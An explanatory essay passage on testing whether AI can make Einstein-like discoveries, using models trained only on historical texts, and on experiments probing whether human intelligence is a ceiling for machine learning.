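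Researchers can't simply tell a modern model to forget everything after 1911, because such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old texts. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a Polish model and describes some of the others, and *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM. The table compares four of these models with Llama 3. Tokens are words or parts of words.

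| Model | Text ends in | Adjustable numbers (billions) | Training text (billions of tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.3 | 40 |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946 (several versions) | 4 | 80 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 54 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 260 |
| Llama 3 (largest version) | 2023 | 405 | About 15,000 |

The independent researcher Michael Hla has made the most direct attempt so far, with *GPT-1905* and an earlier model whose training text stops at 1900. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that Hla gave the earlier model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but it usually failed and mostly imitated the style of old books. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that had helped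 Einstein towards general relativity, so even a success would have depended partly on hindsight.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested their model on an easier kind of novelty. They showed it a few example programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked it to write others. Given 100 attempts at each problem, it solved a few. All its correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, it changed a plus sign to a minus, which turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it. Performance improved slowly but steadily with model size.

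Later information can also get into models trained on old texts. Talkie, whose training texts should have ended before 1931, named Franklin Roosevelt and listed his New Deal laws when asked who was president of the United States in 1936. This can happen when a scanned book has the wrong date or a modern introduction. If a model did produce general relativity, researchers would first have to make sure that it hadn't read about the theory.

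These failures are weak evidence for Zahavy's view, because even Talkie was trained on less than a fiftieth as much text as Llama 3, which is far behind the leading models of 2026. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. There may therefore be too little surviving text to train a model as good as today's, unless developers find ways to train models with less text.

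Another experiment, which didn't use old texts, also gives some support to Zahavy's view. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planets that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to 张, the model arrived at a different wrong law for each planetary system. But the model was specialised for orbits, so the result doesn't show that a general system able to run programs and test its own guesses would make the same mistake.

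A fair Einstein test would use a discovery that the developers didn't know in advance, and would let the system request any experiment that was possible at the time. It would also need a clear measure of success, and general relativity has a good one. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity bends passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, and his finished theory of 1915 roughly doubled that figure. A model that reached the second figure from principles it worked out itself would have gone beyond its training texts.

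Success on this test would refute Zahavy's claim and be strong evidence against an abstraction barrier. It would be weaker evidence of how close AI was to a typical adult, who could never have found general relativity. Failure wouldn't show that AI was below human level, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find the theory.

### Tests of the ceiling

Experiments cannot directly show that human intelligence is the upper limit, because someone might later build a more intelligent machine. An experiment could still refute that claim or make it more plausible.

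One test is to give a system more and more computing power, measure its skill at open-ended tasks, and see whether improvement slows near the level of the best humans. A perfect score on these tasks must be hard to reach. Chess is unsuitable because strong players mostly draw, but designing lighter aircraft parts or faster programs could work. The roughly 4,000 mathematical problems from which OpenAI drew its October results could also work, since the model left more than nine tenths of them unsolved. Researchers could give each new system the same problems.

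If AI skill kept rising at a similar rate well past the best people in many unrelated fields, the claim that humans are near the limit would be hard to defend. Hoel's and Chollet's views would look much more plausible if skill levelled off near the best people in every field. But one method could level off because of its training data or design, so a second method would have to level off at the same point. Researchers would also need to choose the scale beforehand, since the same chess results look like slow progress in Elo points and explosive growth in strength. The results in games and mathematics are a start, but they don't yet show whether skill keeps rising past the human level in most open-ended work.

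Chollet's claim that people are nearly perfect learners allows a more precise test, at least in small worlds. Suppose a game follows one of $N$ equally likely sets of rules, and each action reveals the answer to one yes-or-no question. However clever the player, identifying the rules takes on average at least

$$\log_2 N$$

actions. With a million possible sets of rules, that is about 20. If people needed 22, a machine could hardly improve on them. If they needed 60, a machine could learn up to three times as efficiently. Psychologists have compared people with ideal learners in simple tasks for decades, but the calculation becomes impractical for rich games, and nobody has a list of the possible rules of real life.

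Astra needed about half as many actions as the median player, so the median player can't have been close to the limit unless Astra had practised on similar games. Comparing Astra with the very best players would be a harder test of Chollet's claim.

Mathematicians are unintentionally testing David Deutsch's view that people can understand anything that can be understood. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge made with Claude and released in November has passed every computer check, but hardly anyone can follow it. If mathematicians turn it into an explanation that a good graduate student can learn, Deutsch's view will have passed a demanding test. If they still can't after decades of trying with every available tool, his view will look weaker, though he could always answer that they need more time.
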